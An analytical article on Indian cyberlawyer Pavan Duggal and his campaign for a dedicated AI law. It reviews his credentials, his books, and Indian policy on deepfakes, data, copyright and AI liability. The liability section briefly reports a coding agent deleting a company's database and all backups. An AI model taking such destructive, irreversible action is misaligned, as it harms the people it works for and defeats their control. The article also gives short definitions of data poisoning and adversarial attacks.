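# Pavan Duggal on cyberlaw and the legal regulation of artificial intelligence

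## Who is Pavan Duggal, and what has he built?

Pavan Duggal is an Indian advocate who practises before the Supreme Court of India and specialises in cyberlaw, which covers computers, networks and electronic data, including online crime, contracts and evidence. Since about 2018 he has also written and campaigned on the law of artificial intelligence (AI). His main demand is that India pass a law specifically for AI instead of relying on older laws, and he also wants international rules. In July 2025 he presented ten principles for AI legislation, which he calls the Duggal Doctrine. He also called a one-day meeting, the International AI Accountability Forum, for 14 May 2026 in New Delhi.

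Readers outside India are most likely to come across Duggal in the programme of a United Nations technology meeting, or as the head of a body such as the International Commission on Cyber Security Law. In India he is familiar as a press commentator and writer of opinion pieces. He created the bodies he heads, and most of what is in print about them and about him is based on text he supplied.

### From the bar to cyberlaw

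Duggal studied at St. Stephen's College and the Faculty of Law in Delhi, according to his Udemy instructor profile, *Dr. Pavan Duggal*. According to his LinkedIn page, also titled *Dr. Pavan Duggal*, he began practicing in October 1988 and founded his firm, Pavan Duggal Associates, in January 1998. He started Cyberlaws.Net, a consultancy, the same year. India had no general statute on electronic commerce or computer crime until Parliament passed one in 2000. Duggal reports that he gave "foundational inputs" to that statute and its later amendments, but he does not name a provision that he shaped.

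Sources differ on Duggal's rank at the bar, and "advocate" is the safer description. *Pavan Duggal*, an author note from the Indian broadcaster NDTV, describes him as a "Senior Advocate", a formal designation that India's Supreme Court or a High Court confers on selected lawyers. His own Udemy profile and *Dr. Pavan Duggal*, Foundry's speaker listing for an industry conference in May 2026, both use only "Advocate". A lawyer who held the designation would be unlikely to leave it out of a profile that runs to thousands of words.

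Much of his early work concerned domain names and online fraud. In 2003 and 2004 he sat on the nominating committee of ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. *Dr. Pavan Duggal*, a profile on the website of his annual International Conference on Cyberlaw, Cybercrime & Cybersecurity, credits him with legal strategy in *CBI v. Arif Azim*, an early prosecution of a call-centre worker who had used an American's card details to buy a television. It also credits him with writing the legal chapter of a Reserve Bank of India working group's report on electronic banking.

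He also took up free speech, criticising police use of section 66A of the 2000 statute in a column listed by Business Standard in February 2013. The section made it a crime to send "offensive" messages online. He says on LinkedIn that he advised the civil society organisation Common Cause and drafted its petition against section 66A and two other sections. The Supreme Court struck down section 66A in 2015.

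### The IT Act, intermediaries and safe harbour

The Information Technology Act, 2000, or IT Act, gave electronic records and signatures legal force and created offences such as hacking. The Act uses "intermediary" for a service that stores or passes on other people's content, such as a social network, search engine or internet provider. Section 79 gives intermediaries a safe harbour, or immunity for what their users post, if they meet certain conditions. Usually, the service must not start the transmission, choose who receives it or alter its contents. It must also follow the government's due-diligence rules and remove unlawful material once it has actual knowledge of it, which the Supreme Court in 2015 took to mean a court order or a government notice. A service that fails these conditions loses its immunity and is subject to the ordinary law. Parliament drafted section 79 with other people's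 content in mind, long before programs could compose fluent text, and how far it can protect the maker of a chatbot is an open question.

The Delhi High Court appointed Duggal amicus curiae, an independent lawyer who assists the court, in *X v. Union of India*. The case concerned a woman whose photographs someone had copied from her social media accounts to a pornographic website, and the court had to decide what search engines and websites must do to remove such images from the internet. Its April 2021 judgment thanked Duggal for "invaluable assistance", which makes his role in the case one of the best-supported items in his record.

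### AI law as a branch of cyberlaw

Duggal came to AI through cyberlaw, and his definition of AI law reflects that. On his annual conference's web page about the Artificial Intelligence Law Hub, which he heads, he defines AI law as an "emerging sub-discipline, within the Cyberlaw umbrella", devoted to the legal, policy and regulatory issues that concern AI as a whole. He has also placed the law of the metaverse (shared virtual worlds in which people act through avatars) within cyberlaw.

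Classifying AI law as part of cyberlaw affects which questions a lawyer asks first. A cyberlawyer looking at an AI system sees questions with a thirty-year history: which country's courts have jurisdiction over a foreign service, what a platform owes to people it has never dealt with, and whether a computer's output counts as evidence. AI does raise those questions, but a good deal of AI harm occurs where cyberlaw has played little part, such as in a hospital's diagnosis or a bank's refusal of a loan. Lawyers in those areas would start from negligence, product liability or discrimination law. Duggal's definition is broad enough to include such cases, but it does not explain why they should belong to cyberlaw.

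### The organisations

Duggal has tended to publish a book on each new technology and then set up a body named after it. His blockchain primer dates from 2017, and his Blockchain Law Epicentre followed in February 2018. He published *Artificial Intelligence Law* in September 2017 and set up the AI Law Hub in June 2018. *The Metaverse Law* appeared in September 2021, and the Metaverse Law Nucleus held its first conference in March 2022.

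Duggal is chief executive of the Hub, which exists to track and study legal developments in AI. Its most visible product is a series of talks. ITU's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Regulation* (2024) records one of them, a 45-minute session on 31 May 2024 at a forum of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology. Duggal moderated it remotely. Two of the four other panellists held posts in his university and conference, and a third directed Globethics, an ethics network on whose board Duggal sits. The fourth was Alfredo Ronchi, a professor at the Politecnico di Milano.

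The Global AI Law and Governance Institute is the newer research body. Duggal is its founder and president, and it says it emphasises the Global South. It abbreviates its name as both GAILGI and GALGI, sometimes on the same page, as in GALGI's *Organizers*. Its main output is the July 2025 summit in New Delhi. GALGI's *GSAIET 2025* names the organisers as the Institute, the Hub and Duggal's law firm, "in academic collaboration with Cyberlaw University", and all four bodies are Duggal's. The organisers also report a volume of proceedings with Duggal as principal author, which they describe as peer-reviewed and "ISBN-registered". An ISBN identifies a book and does not indicate its quality.

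Duggal founded the International Commission on Cyber Security Law and has chaired it since January 2015. It is not a treaty body or a panel of states, though its name suggests one. His Udemy profile has a single phrase about its work on the cybersecurity side of AI systems and lists no publication under its name. The commission is most visible in newspapers and event programmes, which often introduce him as its chairman.

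Duggal is the founder and "honorary chancellor" of Cyberlaw University, a website that offers online courses, some of which are also sold on Udemy. It had 44 courses by 2023, and the subjects now include AI law, AI ethics and privacy, and AI regulation. His profile mentions certificates but no degrees. He also has the title of chief evangelist at the Metaverse Law Nucleus, which deals with the rights and liabilities of avatars, including those controlled by AI. It held conferences with his law firm in March 2022 and May 2023.

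The oldest of his large events is the annual International Conference on Cyberlaw, Cybercrime and Cybersecurity, which he has directed since 2014. By his figures, it draws about 1,500 people and has the support of more than 165 organisations. Its sessions have covered AI, blockchain, wearable devices and cyberbullying, and he launched his book on the Duggal Doctrine at the 2025 meeting.

### The books on AI

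The dates below come from LinkedIn up to 2019 and from Udemy after that.

| Date | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | *Artificial Intelligence Law* | General survey of legal and policy issues |
| March 2018 | *Cyber Security Law Thoughts on IoT, AI & Blockchain* | Common legal principles for securing new technologies |
| August 2018 | *Artificial Intelligence & Cyber Security Law* | Where the two fields meet |
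| October 2019 | *Artificial Intelligence – Some Legal Principles* | Principles on which regulation could rest |
| 2023 | *ChatGPT & Legalities* | Copyright, misinformation and users' rights |
| 2023 | *GPT-4 & Law* | Legal problems of more advanced generative AI |
| 2023 | *Law and Generative Artificial Intelligence* | Liability for "hallucinations", the falsehoods a model makes up |
| 2024 | *Artificial Intelligence Agents and Law* | Agentic AI: systems that make contracts or purchases with little human direction |
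| July 2025 | *AGI and Law* | Artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities |
| 2025 | *Regulating AI Vortex: The Duggal Doctrine* | His ten principles for legislation |

Some of these dates differ between his own pages. The Udemy profile dates *Artificial Intelligence Law* to 2021 instead and lists *Quantum Computing Law* as forthcoming, although according to LinkedIn the latter was on sale in July 2018. New editions might explain both differences, but the profile mentions none.

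The subjects of Duggal's books follow the news closely. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and he had a book on it for sale by the next spring. He can publish this quickly because many of his titles are e-books on Amazon. *Artificial Intelligence Law* came out through Amazon's self-publishing service, which requires no outside editor or reviewer. In July 2018 he issued four e-books, including two on the same day, one about quantum computing and the other about cryptocurrency law in Belarus. By contrast, Universal Law Publishing brought out the second edition of his section-by-section commentary on the IT Act in 2017. His standing as a legal author rests more on books like that one than on the AI titles.

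Duggal's book total also counts some works more than once. On his Udemy page, he now puts it at 203 in one place and 202 in another. A numbered list of his works, hosted by ITU, counts the e-book and paperback of a title separately, as well as successive editions, so twelve entries on AI cover six works. About 60 of the first 180 entries are paperbacks of titles already on the list. Without the duplicates and later editions, those 180 entries come to roughly 115 separate works.

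### What outside bodies confirm

Several institutions confirm parts of his career. The ITU's session pages show that he ran events at its forums, including one recorded in ITU's *Round Table on Cyberlaw, Cybercrime & Cybersecurity* (2023). The Asian Domain Name Dispute Resolution Centre, which settles disputes over web addresses, publishes a panellist profile of him, and Globethics' *Pavan Duggal* confirms that he sits on that foundation's board. Brazil's federal audit court hosts his slides on AI regulation and ChatGPT, *Regulatory & Governance Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, which he prepared for a summit of the G20 countries' public auditors. These records show that he took part, but they are weaker evidence of influence, since being on a programme is little indication that anyone acted on the talk.

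The biographies attached to such records are less trustworthy than the records themselves. *A Brief Profile of Dr. Pavan Duggal*, published by the domain-name centre ADNDRC, matches the biography on the 2024 ITU page word for word over long stretches, and both have the same stray footnote number after the same sentence. *Mr. Pavan Duggal*, his entry in a directory of UNESCAP, the UN's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific, opens in the first person with "I am a practicing advocate". A claim that appears on all three institutional websites therefore probably comes from a single statement by Duggal.

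His student numbers have no other source. The count rose from 28,500 in the domain-name profile to 31,500 in 2024 and 32,500 in 2026, while the number of countries stayed at 174 and the number of languages at 53. In the earlier texts, students "subscribed" to courses, but the Udemy profile describes them as professionals who completed the courses. That is a much stronger claim, since many people who enrol in online courses never finish.

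The rankings are weaker evidence still. Duggal presents himself as one of the top four cyber lawyers in the world without saying who compiled the list, and the supporting link in the ADNDRC profile appears to lead to a 2013 blog post. He also writes that "every major AI platform", including ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok, has "independently validated" him as the leading authority in his field. Chatbots cannot validate such a claim, because a language model produces its answer from patterns in its training text, sometimes with web pages it has just retrieved, and applies no fixed standard for comparing lawyers. If someone's profiles repeat "foremost authority" on dozens of sites, that phrase becomes a likely answer. Agreement between six chatbots adds little evidence, because they draw on much the same web, and each new profile that reports their answers adds more of the same text for later models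 to be trained on. The 2026 profile still cites Google Bard, a name that Google retired in February 2024.

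## What does he think is missing from Indian law?

Besides a law written for AI, Duggal wants India to adopt a national cybersecurity framework and create one authority to oversee AI across the ministries. He made the case in *India's AI Legal Crisis*, published in Outlook India in February 2026, when New Delhi was hosting an international AI summit. India has more law on these subjects than the article suggests. But a High Court judge and government officials have since come close to his view that the old IT Act does not fit some of them, especially the status of chatbots.

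### The case for a dedicated AI law

Duggal starts with the IT Act, which Parliament passed before smartphones existed. It has no provision on AI, machine learning, algorithmic decisions or the status of AI-generated content, so judges have to stretch its wording to cover disputes about AI. By his account, they are settling some large questions this way, including who is liable when an AI system causes harm and how existing criminal offences apply to people who use AI to commit them. Companies cannot be sure of their duties until a court rules, and two people who suffer the same harm may get different results.

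Old law becomes a problem when its wording supports two opposite answers, so Duggal's case is stronger on some subjects than on others. A statute's age alone proves little. Indian courts still apply the Contract Act of 1872, and it works for online sales.

He also argues against voluntary rules because security, transparency and audits of algorithms cost money. If they are optional, the companies that pay for them will mostly be those that were already careful, and those most likely to do harm will skip them. He adds that India's business culture, with its "creative improvisation and regulatory workarounds", makes voluntary rules even weaker there. In September 2026, he said that people in India tend to act only when a rule has the force of law (Chundawat, *India Urged to Establish Agentic AI Laws to Safeguard Sovereignty*, 2026).

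The point about cost is persuasive, although big customers and the fear of lawsuits also push some companies to behave. The point about culture is weaker because Duggal gives no evidence for it. Businesses skilled at working around rules would presumably try to work around a statute too, so a binding law would help only if it were enforced.

The government took the opposite view in its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025. One of their seven principles, or "sutras", is "Innovation over Restraint", which means that, other things being equal, responsible innovation comes before caution. A committee had reviewed Indian law on data protection, competition, employment, consumer protection, crime and other subjects, and concluded that existing laws could address many AI risks. In December 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that India did not need a single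 AI law for all sectors at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). There is some sense in this, because the Reserve Bank knows more about lending than a new AI regulator would and can already give orders to banks.

The official position was closer to Duggal's than the slogan suggests. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office, concedes that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that it is unclear how liability divides between developers, deployers and users. It calls for an urgent review of the law and for targeted amendments on classification, liability, data protection and copyright, all of which are on Duggal's list. The action plan includes new laws, but only in the long term. The remaining dispute was mostly over whether to amend old statutes one at a time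 or write a new one now.

Duggal denies that a law would slow innovation, arguing that businesses invest more confidently when they know their liabilities. In a May 2026 interview with the news agency ANI, published by the Tribune as *India needs dedicated AI law as current legal framework inadequate* (2026), he asked for "minimal regulation" with very clear rules and warned against over-regulation. He also called for a National AI Accountability Authority to "make all AI algorithms accountable to law" and give remedies to people harmed by AI.

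Those two wishes are hard to reconcile. "All AI algorithms" would include spam filters and route planners, and he set no threshold of size or risk to exclude them. He also did not say whether the authority would license systems in advance, investigate complaints or award compensation. Licensing every algorithm could not count as minimal regulation, though an agency that only awarded compensation might.

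Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, supports a statute for a reason that Duggal's article leaves out. A single ministry issues India's binding rules on AI without a vote in Parliament, and it can drop them just as easily. The rules also bind companies far more than the state. Pattanaik's example is a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because a government computer system had confused her late husband with a car owner with a similar name. Officials accepted the system's result, and by Pattanaik's account no law obliged them to check it. Duggal does complain that people cannot understand or challenge a decision by an opaque system, which would cover her case, but he writes mainly about businesses.

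### Is an AI company an intermediary?

Duggal says that nobody has settled whether AI companies qualify for the safe harbour in section 79, and he does not say how he would decide it.

Other lawyers share this doubt. In *Artificial Intelligence under India's IT Rules*, Rajkotwala and Ghopesh (2026) read the Act as defining an intermediary by what it does with existing electronic records. Some AI services may fit that definition, but a chatbot fits it poorly because it produces a new record. According to a practitioners' guide from the legal publisher Chambers, AI-generated content is unlikely to pass the part of the section 79 test that rules out editorial control.

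The IT ministry has nonetheless used intermediary law to deal with AI. When people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make unlawful images, the ministry pressed X for details of Grok's design, data inputs and filters and rejected the company's reply as "inadequate", according to the Supreme Court Observer. The ministry has some leverage because X wants to keep its immunity for users' posts, but this does not settle whether X ever had immunity for what Grok produced.

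The Calcutta High Court considered the question on 20 May 2026, the day of Duggal's ANI interview. IndiaMART, an online marketplace for businesses, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT's answers left out its links. OpenAI said this was because IndiaMART is on the US trade office's list of "notorious markets". The court refused to order OpenAI to show the links while the case continues, and took the provisional view that ChatGPT is an "originator", the IT Act's term for someone who generates or sends an electronic message. The Act's definition of an originator excludes intermediaries, so if this view stands after the trial, OpenAI will have no safe harbour for ChatGPT's answers.

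JSA's *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the finding as only an early signal, because the court has still to hear technical evidence. The judge observed that the IT Act predates modern AI and asked for legislation that would create a distinct liability for AI platforms. This supports Duggal better than anything in his own article, because it comes from a judge who had just tried to apply the Act to a chatbot. Existing law was still enough to decide the application, though. IndiaMART lost because no contract or statute gave it a right to appear in ChatGPT's answers.

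### Deepfakes and the labelling rules

India's first binding rules aimed at AI deal with deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio made or altered with AI, often to put a real person into a scene that never happened. The IT ministry issued them on 10 February 2026 as amendments to the existing rules for intermediaries, and they took effect on 20 February. Obhan (2026), in *India's New Deepfake Regulation*, notes that companies had barely ten days to rebuild their moderation systems, although the ministry had consulted the public on an earlier draft.

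The rules define "synthetically generated information" as audio or visual material that AI has created or altered so that it looks real. The definition excludes routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work. Services must label synthetic material clearly and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata (hidden information in the file) that helps trace the material's origin. According to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026), platforms now have three hours instead of 36 to remove unlawful material after a court or competent authority flags it. They must also answer users' complaints faster and do more to detect unlawful synthetic content themselves. A service that breaks the rules risks losing its safe harbour.

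Duggal calls this "a genuine step forward", particularly against deepfakes and misinformation. He thinks it is insufficient because labelling does nothing about bias, security or who pays for harm, and because the rules don't settle how AI companies are classified. The definition covers only sound and pictures, which supports his view, since a chatbot that gives false medical advice in writing is outside the labelling duty. Labels are also least effective against the people who cause most of the trouble. A fraudster who clones a voice for a phone call has no reason to mark it as synthetic and may never use a platform that would.

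Khushbu Jain, another advocate at the Supreme Court, judges the same rules more favourably. She sees them as openly narrow. They tie synthetic content to existing criminal law and give victims a clearer way to demand removal, and she does not expect any statute to stop people believing what they want to. She and Duggal hardly disagree about what the rules do, but she assesses them as a measure against deepfakes, while he assesses them as a substitute for an AI law, though the ministry never presented them as one.

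In April 2026 the ministry proposed tightening the labelling duty, according to Mondaq's *The Rising Tide of Deepfakes in India* (2026). The draft would require a label to stay visible throughout a video, so that people could not remove it by trimming the opening. But the change would not address any of Duggal's objections.

### Personal data and training

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act) requires a company to have a person's consent, or one of a short list of other grounds, before it processes that person's data. Duggal told ANI that the Act is "not at all adequate" for AI. In a milder Outlook article, he calls it "deeply contested" whether the Act gives enough protection when AI companies treat users' data as if it were public and train on it.

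Section 3 of the Act, which Duggal does not cite, makes this a real problem. It entirely exempts personal data that the person it concerns has made public, and the Act gives the example of someone who posts about herself on social media while blogging. A developer who collects public posts to train a model can therefore argue that the Act does not apply. The exemption does not cover what a user types privately into a chatbot, so the company still needs a legal ground to process it. So Duggal is right that there is a gap, but it is narrower than "not at all adequate" implies. He was also judging the law before most of its duties on companies had taken effect. The government issued the detailed rules only in November 2025 and delayed those duties.

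In the ANI interview he also asked for clear rules on data localisation, which means keeping data on servers inside the country. "We cannot have Indians' data going outside India to be used against them," he said. The DPDP Act already lets the government restrict transfers to particular countries, but companies can otherwise send data abroad. Localisation would make it easier for Indian courts and police to reach the data. It would also raise costs for the many Indian start-ups that rely on foreign models, because each question to a model that runs abroad sends data out of India. Duggal did not say which data should stay in India or how the rules should treat models that run abroad.

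### Copyright

On copyright, Duggal says that Indian law does not settle who is the author of an AI-generated work, who owns it, or whether a developer may train on protected material without permission. Since 1994, the Copyright Act has defined the author of a computer-generated work as "the person who causes the work to be created", but Parliament had simpler programs in mind. The phrase could apply to the user who writes a prompt or the company that built the model. It could also apply to no one, if a court decides that copyright requires more human creativity than a prompt contains.

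Whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work is the more valuable question, and it is before the courts. Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025) distinguishes disputes over what an AI tool produces from a newer one over what goes into it. Output claims are fairly easy to judge because a court can compare the two works. The input dispute is a case that the news agency ANI brought against OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024, alleging that OpenAI used its reports to train ChatGPT. The answer depends partly on whether copying for training counts as "fair dealing", a list of permitted uses that Parliament wrote long before anyone trained a language model.

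A new rule does seem necessary here, though it need not be in an AI statute. In December 2025 a committee of the government's industry department proposed a compulsory licence under which developers could train on any work they had lawful access to and would pay royalties to the owners. Parliament could introduce this licence by amending the Copyright Act. Duggal points out the gap in his article but doesn't say whether he would favour such a licence, an exception allowing developers to train for free, or a requirement to ask permission.

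### Cybersecurity and AI-enabled crime

Duggal sees a legal vacuum in cybersecurity as well as in AI. He writes that dozens of countries have national cybersecurity laws, while India's only binding national standard is a set of rules from 2011. Those rules require companies to take reasonable security measures and refer them to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. He told ANI that the national cybersecurity policy of 2013 had remained "a mere paper tiger".

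Under ISO 27001, an organisation lists the risks to its information, chooses controls to reduce them and has an auditor check that it follows its plan. Duggal objects that the standard was not designed for AI and does not address threats such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. In data poisoning, an attacker adds corrupted examples to a model's training data so that the model misbehaves. In an adversarial attack, the attacker crafts an input that fools the model, such as a slightly altered image that a scanner misreads. A careful company could add both to its list of risks under ISO 27001, but the standard does not require it to. A separate international standard for managing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42001, has existed since 2023, but the article does not mention it. The 2011 rules are also limited to protecting sensitive personal data, which a poisoned model that runs a power grid may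 not hold.

"Vacuum" is still too strong. India has no single cybersecurity statute, but the government's summary of its guidelines lists a national agency for responding to cyber incidents, a centre that protects critical infrastructure, and financial regulators that enforce their own security rules. Since 2022, organisations have had to report cyber incidents to the national agency within six hours. India lacks a common minimum standard across sectors and anything specific to attacks on AI models.

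Duggal's worry about criminal law is less convincing. Most AI-enabled crimes are existing offences committed with new tools. Section 66D of the IT Act punishes anyone who cheats by impersonating another person with a computer, which covers a fraudster who clones a relative's voice to ask for money. Police may struggle to find the caller, but a new definition of the offence would not help them. Cases are harder when an AI system does something criminal that no person intended, because most serious offences require a guilty mind.

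### AI in the courts

The Outlook article treats courts as interpreters of a bad statute and does not propose how they should use AI themselves. The Supreme Court's AI Committee has since issued draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, in June 2026. The Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026) extended the deadline for comments to 15 July.

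The draft would restrict AI to an assisting role and leave every decision of law and fact to a judge. An officer who relies on an AI system would remain accountable for the result and could not plead that the system was opaque or "hallucinated" a precedent. Officers would normally have to check AI output before using it, but could skip the check if they recorded their reasons in writing. Lawyers and litigants would have to disclose AI-generated material in their filings, and a central mechanism would verify it. The courts would also keep a register of their AI systems, audit them and record incidents in a database.

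Duggal had complained in February that India did not require automated decisions to be transparent or explainable. The draft would create such a requirement for the courts, with extra scrutiny for opaque systems and restrictions on them where someone's liberty is at stake. It also suggests that an institution can write its own detailed AI rules without waiting for a general law. Coverage could be uneven, however, because each High Court's chief justice would choose when the regulations take effect there.

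### The government changes its position

The government began to move towards a separate law in the spring of 2026. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported on 29 April that a new official group on AI governance would advocate a unified legal framework for AI companies, including the makers of chatbots. In June the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that a new framework might be necessary. On 3 July S. Krishnan, the IT Secretary and the ministry's senior civil servant, went further, saying that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) reported that he maintained existing law had been adequate for the first problems, but said newer threats might need something more.

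Officials then began to look for gaps in the IT Act and the guidelines. According to Outlook Business' *What Is Safe Harbour and Why Is India Rethinking It*, the subjects under review include safe harbour for AI companies, the liability of developers of advanced models, synthetic media, consent to the use of data, and AI agents. Most of these appear in Duggal's February article, but the reported subjects do not include his accountability authority or data localisation.

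The overlap is weak evidence that he influenced anyone. The official group's plans were public three weeks before his May interview. His Outlook article came earlier, but the government's guidelines had listed many of the same gaps before it appeared. Krishnan attributed the change to the technology, and Vaishnaw did not say what had prompted it. Lawyers, a High Court judge and foreign legislatures were all taking similar positions by the summer.

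The ministry has not adopted Duggal's view of what law can do, either. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days but added that "AI cannot be regulated by just having a law", as Aryan reported in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026). He wants a "techno-legal" approach that combines rules with technical safeguards, and expects industry to take primary responsibility for the risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). But on 23 October he said the risks of AI now warranted a law.

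The consultation paper did not appear on time. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason. The government had not published a draft bill by then either. Meanwhile, sector regulators have continued on their own. On 30 October the telecom regulator issued draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunications, which Rai (2026), in *TRAI & AI*, discusses as a possible roadmap for AI governance in India.

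## Who does he think should answer when AI causes harm?

Duggal currently argues that whoever gives an AI system the freedom to act should answer for what it does, and that their responsibility should grow with that freedom. He has also proposed making AI systems a limited kind of legal person, so that a victim could sue the system itself. The two ideas are in tension, and the public accounts of his work do not reconcile them.

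A person suing for negligence must usually show that a particular defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Suppose a developer tested an AI agent sensibly, a company set it up as instructed, and a user gave it an ordinary task, but it still caused serious harm. The victim may have no remedy. Duggal calls this a "massive accountability vacuum" in his Udemy profile and blames it on the undefined legal status of AI agents in most countries.

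Agents make the problem worse because their work may take effect before anyone checks it. *Acting with AI* (2026) contrasts a chatbot that drafts an email, which the user can read before sending, with an agent told to book the cheapest flight, which may search several airlines and compare prices by itself. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a database and all its backups at the start-up PocketOS, according to the company's founder. ThePrint reported that the agent was a Cursor product running on Anthropic's Claude model, so at least three companies could share the blame.

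However, "vacuum" overstates the gap in Indian law. A lawyer quoted in JSA's *Legal Checkpoints for AI Agents Now Mission Critical, Say Experts* (2026) said that liability generally falls on the developer or operator because Indian law does not recognise agents as persons. King Stubb & Kasiva's *Human Responsibility in the Age of Algorithms* reports that Indian regulators increasingly hold firms fully responsible for the results of AI systems, including those bought from vendors. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) questions the wider assumption that AI defeats existing liability rules. Courts still hold someone liable for car crashes, although cars have no legal status either.

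Proof is the harder problem because AI systems are often opaque and can learn by themselves, as Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime* (2026) notes.

### Chatbot falsehoods

According to his profile, Duggal's 2023 book *Law and Generative Artificial Intelligence* pioneered "hallucination liability", but the profile does not explain who would pay or whether the victim would have to prove carelessness. In its description of *GPT-4 and LAW*, from the same year, the publisher promises "a lot of questions" for lawmakers.

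He was more definite in his slides for the G20 auditors, where he warned that ChatGPT was "constantly hallucinating data" and advised against relying on it for an audit until it had improved a great deal. He said auditors who used it and reached wrong conclusions would themselves face the legal consequences, possibly including civil suits and criminal trials. The slide on the developer's duty of care contains only a heading.

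Putting the risk on auditors makes sense because clients pay them for their judgment, but it does little for a stranger whom a chatbot defames. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters faced accusations of embezzlement. He lost in 2025. The journalist had quickly spotted the error, and Walters conceded he had suffered no actual damages. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, the judge also refused to hold OpenAI liable merely for running a system capable of errors, because that would be strict liability, which doesn't require carelessness.

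A rule on hallucination liability would have to specify whether a developer is liable only if it was careless. If so, the rule would add little to the law Walters used. If not, a developer would be liable for every damaging falsehood its chatbot produced, whatever precautions it took, and might stop the chatbot from discussing real people at all.

Cases against a business whose customers use its chatbot are easier. Chugh's *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* describes how a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable in 2024 after the airline's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

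### AI as a limited legal person

Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. A company has it, so it can own property, sign contracts and be sued, while its shareholders normally risk only the money they put in. Duggal wants something similar for AI. According to his profile, this would be "functional legal recognition" and would not put AI on a level with human beings. A victim could then sue one named defendant without having to work out which of several companies was at fault.

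He also supports the proposal by arguing that AI by its nature can cause harm and that it threatens humanity's existence. That is a reason to control AI, but it is hard to see why it favours giving AI its own legal status.

Only a legal person can make a valid contract in India, so a contract that an AI system enters "of its own volition" might not be valid, according to Business Standard's 2018 article *Can artificial intelligence be given legal rights and duties?* Giving AI systems legal personality might settle that doubt.

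The European Parliament considered a similar idea in 2017, when it asked the European Commission to study a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The Commission never proposed one, and by 2020 Parliament saw no need for it. Baeyaert, an independent researcher, takes this retreat as support for keeping humans at the centre of liability law. In 2026, Duggal's profile still listed AI personhood among the core themes of his work.

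### The Duggal Doctrine

Duggal offers the ten principles from his July 2025 summit as a base on which any country could build an AI law.

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic accountability | Developers and deployers answer for their systems' workings, data and results |
| Liability attribution | Clear rules on who is responsible for harm |
| Accountability by design | Audit and explanation features built in from the start |
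| Human-centric governance | Protection of human dignity and autonomy |
| AGI preparedness | Safety boards and advance notice for artificial general intelligence |
| Cross-border accountability | Rules on jurisdiction, and arbitration between countries |
| Transparency and explainability | Decisions that the people affected can understand |
| Digital sovereignty | National jurisdiction over AI used in the country, wherever it comes from |
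| Future-proof regulation | Broad principles with regular updates |
| Supply-chain accountability | Responsibility shared among developers, deployers and platforms |

In his liability attribution principle, Duggal calls for a clear legal framework but leaves the legislature to choose who is liable: the developer, the deployer, the operator "or AI system itself". Because the AI system is on that list, the Doctrine still includes the idea of legal personality for AI.

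Supply-chain accountability is more specific, since it would stop a company from escaping liability just because another company stood between it and the victim. But a legislature could write it in at least two ways. It could let the victim collect the whole sum from any responsible company and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves, or it could make each company pay only its own share. If the developer is bankrupt or out of reach abroad, the victim recovers everything under the first rule but only part of it under the second. The Doctrine's published summary does not choose between them.

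Some of this is possible without a new principle. In the United States, job applicants have sued Workday for discrimination. Workday sells software that employers use to screen candidates, and Chugh recounts that the court allowed claims against it to proceed on the theory that it was acting as the employers' agent.

No government adopted the Doctrine at the summit. Rajiv Mani, the secretary of the law ministry's legislative department, recommended self-regulation and "minimal enabling regulation" in his opening address, according to Digital Terminal's *Dr. Pavan Duggal Leads Historic Legal Dialogue on AI and Emerging Tech*.

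### The two frameworks of 2026

Duggal followed the Doctrine with two frameworks. According to his profile, the AI Accountability Framework 2026, released in January, calls for transparency, binding oversight, algorithm audits, penalties and separate AI boards for different sectors. The Duggal Global Agentic AI Liability Framework, released in March, covers AI agents.

The fullest public account of the March framework is Digital Terminal's *International AI Accountability Forum Concluded Successfully with Landmark Global AI Governance Resolutions*, a trade-press article about Duggal's May 2026 forum that reads like an organiser's announcement. It mentions five levels of autonomy and a "five-tier liability stack" but does not define any level or tier, so an outsider cannot tell who pays first, or whether the second tier pays only when the first cannot.

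Duggal's central rule is that the more autonomy someone grants to an AI system, the more accountable they become for it. This is the best idea in the framework, because under the opposite rule a company could reduce its liability by supervising its AI agents less. For the same reason, he rejects the defence that "the algorithm did it".

He would also treat a system's opacity as an aggravating factor. Taken literally, this would apply to nearly every case involving a large language model, because even its developers can explain only parts of how it reaches an answer. The factor would be more useful if it were limited to opacity that a company could have avoided, such as missing records.

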